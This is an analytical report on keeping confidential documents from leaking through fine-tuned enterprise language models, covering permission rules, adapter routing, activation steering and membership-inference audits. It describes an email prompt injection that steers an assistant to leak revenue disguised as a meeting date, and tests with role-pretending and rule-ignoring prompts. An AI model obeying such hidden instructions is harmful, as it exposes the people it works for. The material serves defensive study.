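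But the rule also withholds many harmless models. It would withhold even Tan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning adapter, which stored none of the secret identifiers, from anyone barred from even one of its training files. If each lawyer in a firm could open 99.9 percent of its files, and the gaps fell at random, fewer than one lawyer in a hundred would pass the check for a model tuned on 5,000 of those files. In practice the gaps are not random, because whole teams tend to have the same rights, and a company can take advantage of this when it chooses the tuning data.

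### Why a filter on the answers cannot replace the rule

Many companies instead scan a model's answers with data-loss-prevention tools. Bhatt and colleagues object that these tools cannot trace an answer back through the weights to particular training documents.

Better pattern matching would not solve this, because the answer about the 3 percent break-up fee reads the same whether the figure came from public filings or from B's memo. A filter could block everything that matches B's files, but it would also block public facts, and A's lawyers could infer from a refusal that B's files contain the figure.

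A model can also disclose a secret in words that have no visible connection to it. Bhatt and colleagues describe an attack in which an outsider emails an employee to suggest a meeting. Hidden text in the email instructs the employee's assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. The assistant finds the figure, $7 million, in the employee's mailbox and drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. When the employee approves the draft, the outsider learns the revenue. A filter would have to treat ordinary dates as suspect to catch this.

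The assistant in this example fetched the secret when it received the request rather than learning it in training, but Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to both. Everyone in an exchange, including the recipients of an email, must be allowed to read every document the assistant fetches and every document in the model's tuning data. If no tuned model meets that condition, perhaps because one recipient works outside the organization, the system uses a public model instead. A policy layer that checked only the person typing the request would not detect that recipient's lack of access.

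### Choosing documents and readers together

A company could tune one model for everybody, but only on documents that everybody may read, which may leave out most of the material that makes tuning worthwhile. At the other extreme, it could tune a separate model for each employee on everything that person may read, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive.

They represent the choice as a graph. Each document and each reader is a point, and a line links a document to each reader who may open it. A reader can be one person or a group with common rights. A biclique is a set of documents and a set of readers in which every document is linked to every reader. A model tuned on a biclique's documents and offered only to its readers is permitted, because each of those readers may open all of the documents.

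Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal work at law firm B. Documents 1 and 2 are contract templates that all three may read. Documents 3 and 4 concern the merger, and the firm doesn't let Cal read them because he advises another client with an interest in the deal.

| Document | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | may read | may read | may read |
| 2 | may read | may read | may read |
| 3 | may read | may read | – |
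| 4 | may read | may read | – |

The graph has ten links. All four documents with Ann and Ben form a biclique of $4\times2=8$ links. Documents 1 and 2 with all three readers form another biclique, with $2\times3=6$ links. The full set of documents and readers is not a biclique, because Cal has no link to documents 3 and 4.

If the firm wants the most links, it tunes on all four documents and Cal gets no tuned model. Counting links gives every reader and document equal weight, which may not suit the firm. Bhatt and colleagues suggest giving some readers and documents more weight in future versions. If Cal counted as two readers, the smaller biclique would also score $2\times4=8$. The firm could also train both models, which requires a second training run, and give Cal the one based on the templates.

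With three readers, anyone can find the largest biclique by hand. With 40, there are about a trillion possible groups of readers, each with its own set of common documents. Bhatt and colleagues cite a 2003 proof by René Peeters that the general problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check that a proposed biclique is valid and count its links, but a method that quickly found the largest one in every graph would also quickly solve many other hard problems.

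This difficulty affects only how useful the model is. A biclique smaller than the largest satisfies the rule too, so a poor search leaves out documents or readers without exposing anything.

### The heuristic behind the product

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. They report that their initial solution is part of Copilot Tuning, a Microsoft product that organisations use to fine-tune models on their own documents. The procedure takes each distinct access list in the collection as a candidate group of readers. It gathers every document that the whole group may read, then adds any other reader who may open all of those documents. It discards candidates with too few readers or documents and keeps the remaining candidate with the most links.

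The example has only two distinct lists. "Ann, Ben, Cal" gives documents 1 and 2 and a score of 6, while "Ann, Ben" gives all four documents and a score of 8, so the procedure finds the best answer.

The procedure can also miss the highest-scoring combination of documents and readers. Suppose a firm has just two documents, one open to Ann, Ben and Cal and the other to Ann, Ben and Dee. Starting from either access list, the procedure finds one document with three readers, which scores 3. Both documents with Ann and Ben as readers would score 4, but the procedure never considers this combination because neither document's list is exactly Ann and Ben.

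Bhatt and colleagues' method is guaranteed to find the largest biclique only when its group of readers exactly matches some document's access list. They argue that this is likely in large companies, where a few groups control access to many files. Having few distinct lists also keeps the search fast. With 200 distinct lists and 100,000 documents, it requires about 20 million comparisons. The argument is plausible, but they do not report how many documents or employees the resulting models cover in a real company.

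If an administrator has already decided who should use the model, the software only has to go through the documents once and keep those that all the chosen readers may open. The early preview of Copilot Tuning worked much like this. As Microsoft described it, the person building a model selected files and security groups, which are named sets of employees with common permissions. The product then dropped every file that the chosen groups could not access and suggested other groups that would let it include more files.

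### Tenants with no common reader

Nobody at firm A may read firm B's private files, or vice versa, so in the graph each firm's documents link only to its own readers. A biclique containing a private document from each firm would need a reader linked to both, and no such reader exists. The rule therefore forbids training one model on both firms' private data, however little of that data the weights would retain.

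Each firm may still have its own model. The access rules would also allow a model tuned only on drafts the firms have already exchanged, because people at both firms can read them. Only a contractor with rights to both firms' files could use a pooled model.

This rule gives a clear answer for a vendor who has not yet trained anything. For an existing model that serves both firms, the rule implies only that neither should be using the model. It provides no way to measure or remove what pooled training has already put into the weights.

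In its documentation, Microsoft uses "tenant" to mean a whole customer organisation. It keeps customers apart by giving each its own private tuned models and by not using any customer's data to train general models for others. The all-documents rule applies inside one organisation, between departments or teams like Cal's and Ann's.

### The product's changing form

Chandra (2025), a co-author of the research, presented the product in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* in May 2025. At the launch, Microsoft (2025) suggested, for example, that a law firm could tune a model on its own style and expertise to draft documents and arguments. Access was still limited in April 2026, when Microsoft announced a public preview for organisations with at least 5,000 Copilot licences, in a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

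A few months later, according to the notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft announced that it would pause tuning while it moved the feature to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants. Any run unfinished on August 20, 2026 would be lost. A new preview was scheduled to start in September, with general availability in December. Assistants that already used tuned models would keep using them, so their permissions still matter.

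The same rule applies to a newer offering. In Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026), Chandra writes that only people who could see the underlying data can access the models built from it. The offering's early customers include McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm.

### Wrong access lists and incomplete records

The proof takes the access lists as given, and in real companies they contain mistakes. Suppose someone at firm B shares the merger memo with the whole firm on Monday, the firm tunes a model on Tuesday, and an administrator corrects the list on Wednesday. From then on, the file server denies Cal access to the memo. But the model may have learned the memo's contents, and the check approved Cal as a user of the model on Tuesday. Microsoft acknowledges in an account of its own use of Copilot that its employees sometimes overshare sensitive data, and it describes the tools it uses to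 detect this. Bhatt and colleagues leave the detection of incorrect lists to future work.

The check also covers only the listed tuning documents, and other material can enter a model. In the early version of Copilot Tuning, experts reviewed generated training examples and gave feedback on them. An expert who has read the merger file could add a fact from it while correcting an example for a model that Cal may use. Microsoft also describes reinforcement learning from users' reactions to answers and presents Frontier Tuning as a system that learns from each interaction. If Ann pastes part of document 3 into a question and the system learns from that conversation, document 3 has contributed to the model without being on the list.

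The software could still apply the rule by treating each conversation as a document whose readers are the people who took part, though very few conversations would then be open to everyone who uses the model. The Frontier Tuning announcement does not explain how access rights apply to what the system learns in use. Even with a complete list, showing that the recorded run produced these particular weights takes separate evidence.

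Bhatt and colleagues also start from a publicly pre-trained model, which anyone may use. If the base model had learned B's private files, everyone would still pass the check, because the check covers only what the later tuning adds. Microsoft has committed not to train its own foundation models on customer data. A customer has to rely on that commitment, because its policy layer cannot read the base model or the tuned one. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, they can block open-source and external base models, but this only limits whose assurances they rely on.

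### Permissions withdrawn after training

Even if every list and record is correct on the day of tuning, access can change later as people change teams. Suppose Ann leaves the merger team and the firm removes her from the access list of document 3. On an ordinary file server, this protects the document completely if she never opened it. If a model was tuned on the document, she may still be able to get its contents by asking the model questions.

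An assistant that looks up documents to answer a question does not have this difficulty. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning overview*, it searches the content when the user asks, so the search can apply the permissions in force then. A model's weights contain whatever the documents contributed during training, and no permission applies to an individual part of them.

Copilot Tuning copies the selected files into a snapshot. According to Microsoft's administrators' guide, the snapshot keeps the permissions in force at tuning time, and later changes to the files do not update it. Data loss prevention and retention policies on the original files do not apply to the snapshot. In an earlier FAQ, Microsoft recommended treating each model as a copy of its training data and noted that the model stays the same when someone deletes or changes the original data.

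This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's broader assurance in the product overview that tuned assistants honour the access lists of the training data and return only information that users are authorised to access. The assurance can hold on the day of the tuning. For it to hold afterwards, something has to compare the current lists with the current users, and the administrators' guide describes no such comparison. According to the guide, an assistant's owner can change who shares it at any time. If the product does not repeat the check then, the owner could add Cal to the assistant tuned on all four documents.

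Some access changes take effect automatically. In the early preview, only members of the chosen security groups could use a model, so someone who left a group lost access to both the model and the group's files. This does not help when a single file's access list changes but the group's membership stays the same.

A policy layer could close the gap by repeating the test $S\subseteq R(u)$ with current lists at every request. The test takes little compute, but as soon as Ann lost access to document 3, she would lose the entire model, including the templates she may still read. Ben would keep his access. As such changes accumulate, fewer people can use the model. Bhatt and colleagues write that security must hold when the lists change, but they do not propose a method.

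Administrators who need to act quickly should be careful which control they use. Microsoft writes in one passage of its guide that disabling tuning for an organisation prevents the use of tuned assistants, but in another that existing assistants remain usable. Blocking an individual assistant restricts its use immediately, and deleting it also deletes the tuned model and the snapshot. Both affect Ben as well as Ann.

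To give Ann a tuned model again, the firm has to train one without document 3. Microsoft also requires retraining when someone whose data was used to train a model makes a valid deletion request under privacy law. In the early preview, Microsoft estimated that a tuning run would take a few hours to several days.

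## Permissioned models: separate adapters and permission signals

Under the all-documents rule, Ann loses the whole tuned model if she loses access to one document. Firm B could limit that loss by training one adapter on the contract templates and another on the merger files, then loading for each person only the adapters whose training documents that person may read. When Ann leaves the merger team, she loses the merger adapter but keeps the template adapter.

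*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early scheme of this kind, in which each adapter inherits the access category of its training data. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) added ways to serve people with several kinds of access, a proof that the data stay apart, and an audit to check that a running system matches the proof. Its basic unit is the security domain, a collection of records that all require the same credentials. Firm B's templates, for example, form one domain and its merger files another.

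### One adapter, merged adapters or an adapter per combination

Jayaraman and colleagues call their simplest mechanism Activate. Each domain has its own LoRA adapter, and each batch of training examples comes from one domain and changes only that domain's adapter. When a request arrives, the system looks up the user's domains and switches on the matching adapters. This works well for a user with one domain, but when a user has several, the server averages the adapters' activations and the adapters disrupt each other. Jayaraman and colleagues found a catastrophic loss of quality beyond two domains.

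Merge combines the adapters' weights in advance, once for each set of domains that some user holds. It tolerates more domains than Activate, but quality still falls with every adapter added. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document on the model Qwen3-8B and averaged the weights of the adapters that a search selected for each question. On questions about company earnings reports, accuracy fell from 34.5 percent with one adapter to 4.9 percent with three. The model scores 2.9 percent with no document, so averaging three adapters removed nearly all of their benefit.

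A better formula for merging adapters may not help much. *PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) tested the common idea that adapters interfere because their weight changes point in overlapping directions. It compared plain averaging with a method designed to preserve those directions, and the results were almost identical.

Union trains a new adapter on the pooled data of each combination of domains instead of merging adapters. It gives the best quality of the three, and it amounts to the all-documents rule applied to adapters, because everyone who uses an adapter may read all of its training data. Its drawback is the amount of training, since ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations and each domain's data would go into 512 of them. Jayaraman and colleagues expect real organisations to need far fewer combinations. But to remove one document, the firm must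 retrain every adapter trained on that document's domain, whereas with Activate it would retrain only one.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, 2025) uses a design close to Activate. It stores each adapter with numerical summaries of its training documents. For each request, the system selects adapters that the user may use and whose documents resemble the question, then weights their responses by the same similarity scores, so no part of the system has to learn which adapter suits which question. On two datasets, AC-LoRA matched or exceeded leading methods of mixing adapters. Lazier and colleagues describe its isolation guarantee as strong. As in *Permissioned LLMs*, the guarantee depends on training each adapter on one permissioned dataset and loading only the adapters the user may use.

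### What correct routing proves

The proof depends on how it defines a relevant response. Let $S_u$ be the set of domains that user $u$ may access, and let $W_{S_u}$ be the parameters that training on those domains changed. A response is *relevant* to $S_u$, whatever its topic, if the model generates it with $W_{S_u}$ and any parameters that belong to no domain. Access control is correct if every response to each user $u$ is relevant to $S_u$.

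Jayaraman and colleagues argue that the server answers only with adapters trained on data the user is permitted to access. Their premises are that training sends each domain's data only to the adapters assigned to it, that the surrounding system identifies each user's domains correctly, and that users cannot alter the result.

For law firms A and B, let $W_0$ be the base model's weights and $\Delta_A(D_A)$ the adapter trained on A's documents. What A receives is

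$$\mathrm{Out}_A\big(a;\ W_0+\Delta_A(D_A)\big).$$

B's documents, $D_B$, do not appear in this expression, so A's answers do not depend on them. A policy layer can establish this without reading the model's weights, but it needs a reliable record of which documents each adapter was trained on and which adapter the server loaded for each request.

The expression contains $W_0$, but the definition exempts it by treating it as belonging to no domain, much as the Batch Isolation Checker and GIFT gave weights a neutral label. If the base model had learned B's memo, every response to A would still count as relevant and the proof would still be valid.

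Jayaraman and colleagues faced this uncertainty with one of their datasets, RCV1, which consists of Reuters news articles from 1996 and 1997. They do not know whether the base models had trained on it. The models' initial loss was high, meaning that they predicted the articles poorly, so the researchers infer that the models had either never trained on the articles or had forgotten them. That inference is reasonable for an experiment, but a law firm would need stronger evidence, because the models could have memorised a few articles and still have a high average loss over all 45,622.

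The same assumption appears in practical software. In *Secure LLM inference*, Venkatesh, Penumalla and colleagues describe an open-source gateway that checks a user's identity and role, picks a suitable adapter and forwards the request. Users without permission get answers from the base model alone, which the paper describes as general knowledge. Whether that description is true depends on how someone else trained the base model.

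Any other component that tenants share needs the same scrutiny. In *PermDoRA*, a shared baseline adapter sits beneath the adapters for individual domains, so separation holds only if everyone is allowed to read all of the baseline's training data. *AdapterSwap* chooses adapters with a statistical model fitted to sample documents from every partition, so a change in B's samples could change which of A's own adapters the system loads for A. *SEQR* (2025) rules out training a router on data from several protected collections, because attackers can extract information about training data from a trained component.

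Routing can also work perfectly and still deliver an adapter that contains private data. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a system in which a secret token at the start of the prompt unlocks an adapter trained on an organisation's full documents. Users without the token get a protected adapter, for example one trained with names, addresses and other personal details masked. The router picked the correct adapter every time in tests. But masking covers only what the masking software recognises as personal, so it can miss confidential business terms such as a 3 percent break-up fee.

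### The audit game

A proof about a design does not show that the installed software follows it. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore describe a game between the system and an auditor who may log in as any user.

The auditor first logs in as a user with access to a set of domains, such as firm B's merger files, and asks a question drawn from those files. The auditor then asks the same question as a user with access to none of those domains. Each response gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals about the merger files. If the two scores differ by at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$, the auditor concludes that access control works.

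Access advantage is the average difference over many questions and pairs of users. A system has $\alpha$-access advantage if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{relv}(f(q),S_u)\ominus\mathrm{relv}(f(q),S_v)\big]\ \ge\ \alpha,$$

where $q$ is a question from the domains $S_u$, $\mathrm{relv}$ is the score, $S_v$ is a set of domains with no overlap with $S_u$, and $\ominus$ is a comparison that depends on the kind of score.

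The Utility Gap Index uses answer quality as the score. One version measures quality as the share of answers that match the reference answer word for word. The index is the absolute difference between the two users' scores, averaged over all pairs of domain sets.

The Domain Distinguishability Index uses membership inference, which here scores how familiar a text is to the model. With one domain's adapter switched on, the auditor scores records from that domain's training data and from another domain's. The usual summary is the AUC, the probability that a random record from the active domain scores higher than a random record from the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. Most of these tests need the probability the model assigns to each word, so an auditor who receives only text cannot run them.

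In privacy research, a high AUC is a bad result because it shows that an outsider can recognise training records. Jayaraman and colleagues instead want a high AUC because it confirms that the authorised adapter is active.

### Results on Llama and Mistral

Jayaraman and colleagues ran the audit on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with five datasets divided into domains. They trained once per setting and tried five membership tests. The table gives the range of average AUC values over those tests when each user has one domain.

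| Dataset | Domains | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (questions on hazardous science) | 3 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 3 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |
| RCV1 (news articles) | 4 | 0.93–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |
| PubMedQA (medical articles) | 10 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |

PubMedQA is the hardest case because its ten domains are artificial clusters from one collection. Only one test reached 1.00 on it for both models, and that test corrects for how well the untuned base model already predicts each text.

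The Utility Gap Index varied much more. It reached about 0.50 on SimpleQA and was close to zero on PubMedQA, where an adapter for one cluster does about as well on another. The SimpleQA figure mostly reflects memorisation. The Llama adapters reproduced 55 percent of the answers in their training data but answered only 2 percent of new questions correctly, so a gap of 0.50 can only come from questions seen in training. A single adapter trained on all ten domains got 17 percent of the new questions right. The separate adapters did worse because dividing a small dataset into ten parts left each with too little to learn from.

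When each user has two domains, the choice of mechanism makes a large difference. These are the gaps in word-for-word accuracy, with Llama first and Mistral second.

| Dataset | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.49 |
| GPQA | 0.09 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.31 / 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.59 / 0.62 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.26 |

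For users with one domain, Jayaraman and colleagues consider a gap above 0.2 sufficient to infer that access control works. Ten of the sixteen results for Activate and Merge in this table do not exceed 0.2, although the routing was correct throughout. A small gap can simply mean that the adapters perform worse when combined. Jayaraman and colleagues therefore prefer the Domain Distinguishability Index, which was more robust. With the simplest membership test, merged Llama adapters still scored 0.90 to 0.95 on these four datasets, though only 0.66 on PubMedQA.

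Both indices also detected a system with no working access control. Jayaraman and colleagues fine-tuned one adapter on all domains and put an instruction such as "use domain 1" before each question. The instruction had little effect, with a utility gap near zero and an average AUC between 0.50 and 0.59.

That average can hide extreme values for individual pairs of domains, however. On SimpleQA, one test gave Llama an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so many individual values were near 0 or 1. This can happen if the model ignores the instruction and behaves the same whichever domain the auditor selects. Suppose it predicts sports questions more easily than art questions. The AUC is then high when sports is the active domain and art is the other, and equally far below 0.5 when the roles are reversed, so the two values average to 0.5. An auditor who tested only one pair of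 domains could get a score near 1 from a system with no separation.

### What access advantage leaves out

Jayaraman and colleagues treat access control as all-or-nothing, so they reject probabilistic protections such as differential privacy. Their audit, however, passes a system based on the size of an average difference, and a large difference between an authorised and an unauthorised user does not establish that the unauthorised user learns nothing.

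Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about firm B's merger files, and the share of correct answers is as follows.

| Who asks | Score |
|---|---|
| Authorised user at B | 0.70 |
| Unauthorised user at A | 0.45 |
| Anyone using the untuned base model | 0.40 |

The access advantage is $0.70-0.45=0.25$, which is above the suggested threshold. But A's user scores $0.45-0.40=0.05$ higher than the untuned model, and the formula has no term for that improvement. If one of the extra correct answers was the break-up fee, the model has revealed the secret the firm cared about most, even though that answer changes the average by only 0.01.

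The 0.05 may also be harmless. A's adapter, trained on A's own deals, could produce better guesses about mergers in general, and five questions in a hundred could be luck. But someone may have put one of B's files into A's training data by mistake. Comparison with the untuned model cannot distinguish these explanations, because that model lacks A's documents as well as B's. The auditor would need a second model for A, built in the same way from data known to contain none of B's material.

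Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues do use a baseline in the Utility Gap Index, which they define as the score with a domain's adapter minus the score without it. In the example, this is $0.70-0.40=0.30$. The index measures what authorised users gain from the adapter, but it still leaves out the 0.45.

The original index takes the absolute difference, so it can also miss a complete failure. If a configuration error swaps the adapters for A's and B's users, A's users score 0.70 on B's questions and B's own users score 0.45, but the gap is still 0.25. The Domain Distinguishability Index would reveal this error because the AUC would drop towards 0.

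The AUC can miss a different kind of change, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that under A's model, all of A's records have familiarity scores above 0.8 and all of B's have scores of 0.2. The AUC is 1.0. If B's records then leak into A's adapter and their scores rise to 0.5, the AUC remains 1.0, because A's records still score higher.

*PermDoRA* illustrates how easily people can misread this index. In it, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues report an AUC of about 0.61 for two or three merged domains on both Llama and Mistral. Jayaraman and colleagues had found 0.92 and 0.93 for two merged SimpleQA domains with the same type of test. On Jayaraman's scale, 0.61 is poor because it is far below 1. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues also treat their results as a warning, but because values above 0.5 mean that training data remain recognisable. They therefore describe their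 system as a way to combine domains, not as strict isolation. Their merged models answered barely 1 percent of SimpleQA questions correctly at best, so the low AUC may only show that the adapters had learned little.

The two readings conflict because neither accounts for who uses the adapter. Recognisable traces of B's documents are harmless in B's adapter if only B's staff can load it, but they are a leak in A's adapter, where the index was not designed to detect them.

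### Steering one shared model by permission

The number of adapters grows with the number of roles, so some researchers keep one set of weights for everyone and change the activations according to who is asking. The operator needs write access to the activations while the model runs, so a policy layer that only exchanges text with a vendor's model cannot use this method.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started from the observation that the same question produces visibly different activations when it comes with different permissions. For each of five company departments, they averaged the activations of sample questions at a few middle layers. They call this average the department's anchor. When someone from Sales asks a question, the system measures how far its activations are from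 the Sales anchor. If the distance is small, the model answers normally, and if it is very large, the model refuses. In between, the system shifts the activations towards the Sales anchor and slightly away from the others:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,(c_p-h)-\beta\sum_j (c_j-h).$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $c_p$ is the anchor for the user's department, and the $c_j$ are the anchors for the departments the user may not access. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.02$.

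The experiments used three models and 11,000 synthetic questions. The violation rate measures how often terms restricted to another department occur in the answers. It was 0.025 to 0.047 without control, 0.018 to 0.033 with access rules in the prompt, and 0.005 to 0.009 with steering. Steering also reduced the success rate of attacks in which a user pretended to have another role, from about 90 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. It made responses take 10 to 25 percent longer.

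The drop under attack is substantial, but the violation rate was low to begin with. Zhang and colleagues used invented company data and did no fine-tuning, so the weights contained no department's secrets. The experiment tests whether a model keeps to a department's subject matter, which is easier than withholding something it has memorised.

*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, sets a harder test. The researchers put a medical record into the prompt, asked for details from it, and defined four permission levels that determine which fields the answer may contain. At the lowest level, the model should give only a generic statement, and at the highest it may give the patient's name, address and telephone number.

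Sun and colleagues found that a few directions among the thousands in an activation vector account for most of the change that a permission instruction causes. On Qwen2.5-7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions captured 80 percent of it. Permit therefore intervenes in a small subspace. A learned matrix $R$ extracts 32 numbers from the activations at one layer, $z=Rh$. For permission level $k$, a small learned transformation changes them, and the system adds the change back:

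$$h'=h+\alpha R^{\top}\big(W_k z+b_k-z\big).$$

This is the offset version. A gated version multiplies each of the 32 numbers by a factor between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $R$, $W_k$ and $b_k$ so that the model gives the permitted answers, while the model's own weights stay frozen.

The leakage rate is the share of answers that contain text matching a forbidden field. F1 measures how completely and accurately the answers give the permitted information, with 1 as the maximum. ControlNet is an earlier method that also works on activations.

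| Method | Leakage, Llama-3.1-8B | Leakage, Qwen2.5-7B | F1, Llama | F1, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 96.8% | 97.0% | 0.853 | 0.773 |
| Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 42.2% | 0.832 | 0.538 |
| ControlNet | 1.0% | 17.7% | 0.616 | 0.617 |
| Permit, offset | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Permit, gated | 0.1% | 11.0% | 0.819 | 0.711 |

When prompts told the Llama model to ignore its rules or act as an administrator, the offset version leaked in 1.0 percent of cases, compared with 14.0 percent for rules in the prompt. This is a clear advance in reducing disclosure without ruining the answers. However, the finding of zero leaks rests on about 300 test questions per permission level, which is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 1 percent. Exact text matching would also miss "in her mid-thirties" for a patient whose age of 35 is restricted. Sun and colleagues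 state that Permit offers no formal guarantee and should strengthen existing access controls, not replace them.

### Why the information is still there

In Permit's experiments, the prompt contains the full medical record at every permission level. Raising a user from the lowest level to the highest replaces only $W_k$ and $b_k$, which together contain 1,056 numbers. Given the same record, the same frozen model then outputs the telephone number it left out at the lowest level.

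The formulas lead to the same conclusion. Permit changes 32 directions in the activations of the Llama model and leaves the other 4,064 exactly as they were at that layer. Zhang and colleagues' steering changes all directions but erases none. For a user with one department and four restricted ones, collecting the terms gives

$$h'=0.48\,h+\text{a constant vector}.$$

Anyone who knows the anchors can subtract the constant, divide by 0.48 and recover the original activations. The shift makes certain words less likely in the answer, but whatever $h$ contained about a restricted subject is still in $h'$.

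Sun and colleagues produced the permission signal by putting different permission instructions in the prompt, so the clusters of activations reflect who is asking and under what rules. Unlike an ownership label, the signal does not show where data came from. If B's break-up fee is in the shared weights and A asks about fees, the activations can perfectly fit the pattern for an authorised request from A even though the model computes its answer from B's figure.

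Steering could in principle still achieve noninterference, because noninterference does not require the information to be absent. A policy layer could test this directly for data in the prompt by changing the patient's telephone number, repeating the request at the lowest permission level and comparing the probabilities of the answers. Sun and colleagues counted matching text and did not report such a comparison. The same test for a fact in the shared weights would require retraining the model.

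## Outside tests for a tenant's data in shared weights

Customers can rarely get a vendor to retrain a model to see what changes. Suppose the vendor has already fine-tuned one model on documents from both law firms, A and B, and B wants to know what A's lawyers can now extract from it. B hires an auditor and gives the auditor its files. With A's consent, the auditor also gets an account with the same rights as A's lawyers. The auditor can send questions and read answers. Some services also return the probability of each word, but the weights and the training data stay with the vendor.

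### Asking for the secret

The simplest test is to log in as one tenant and ask for another's confidential data. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on a simulated company with three departments, each with confidential documents such as salary records or budget plans. The researchers asked one department's model about another's secrets, for example what employees in human resources earn. No prompt produced any confidential information.

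This result is of little use for judging pooled fine-tuning, because each department had its own instance of the model and its own documents. The finance department's model had no salary records to reveal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also do not state how many of these prompts they tried, so readers cannot work out what leak rate their finding of zero leaks rules out. They did find leaks in other parts of the system, where 2 of 35 attempts to obtain database credentials succeeded and 2 of 20 log entries exposed information across departments.

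When the number of trials is known, the calculation is short. If a model leaks in a share $p$ of independent trials, the probability of seeing no leak in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred trials without a leak are therefore still consistent with a leak rate of up to 3 percent, and a thousand with a rate of up to 0.3 percent. At 0.3 percent, a service that answers 10,000 such questions a day could still leak 30 times a day.

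The bound also holds only for the kind of question the auditor tried. Suppose that one question in a pool of 10,000 makes the model recite B's memo every time. An auditor who draws 1,000 questions at random will miss it about nine times in ten. The bound of 0.3 percent is still correct, since the true rate across the pool is 0.01 percent, but a lawyer at A who regularly asks that question would see the memo each time. A clean answer also does not establish that nothing crossed over. The llama.cpp server restored the wrong conversation 200 times, but the model repeated the secret in only 126 of those cases.

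A positive answer can mislead too, since the model could also have learned a 3 percent break-up fee from public filings.

### Recognising a training record

Membership inference tests whether a whole document was in the training data, instead of asking for a single fact. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognise how a target model's predictions on its training records differ from its predictions on other records. Their targets were classification models, including some trained on commercial services from Google and Amazon.

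With language models, the usual signal is probability. Training raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so an auditor can score a text $x$ of $L$ tokens by the average

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and call it a training record, or member, if the score exceeds some threshold. A low threshold finds more members but also produces more false positives, which here means accusing the vendor of using a document that it never used. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate that goes with it. The AUC, here the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, summarises all thresholds at once.

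An auditor who receives only text can't compute this score directly, but can test for membership by sampling the model's output. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, ask the model for the next word many times and estimate the probability from how often it gives the right word or a similar one. They repeat this for every word in the text, with either known members or known non-members placed before it, and compare the results. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, give the model the first half of a document, collect 50 or 100 continuations, and measure how much of the real second half reappears in them.

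In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) turn each document into four multiple-choice questions. They classify the document as a member of the training data if the model answers at least two correctly.

### Fine-tuning leaves stronger traces than pretraining

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, typically uses each document only a few times among an enormous number of others. Fine-tuning often goes through a small collection several times, so its documents should be easier to recognise. The evidence mostly supports this.

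For pretraining, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used open models whose developers had published the training data, its random order and copies of the model saved during training. For a given saved copy, they treated data from before that point as members and data from after it as non-members. Because the order was random, the two groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. Six known methods for telling the groups apart scored AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and none was significantly better than chance. Wang and colleagues note that a much more compute-intensive method, which requires pretraining many comparison models, has since succeeded on pretraining data.

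*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using OLMo 2, an open family of models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers matched the training texts and the other texts on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. The best methods reached an average AUC of only 0.68, even though they could use the probability of each word. One of the best, which adjusts its score for how well a text compresses, reached 0.59 on pretraining data, 0.78 on data from a middle stage, and 0.67 on data from the final stage, which includes fine-tuning. The researchers attribute the higher middle-stage result to the kind of data, since curated mathematics problems were especially easy to detect.

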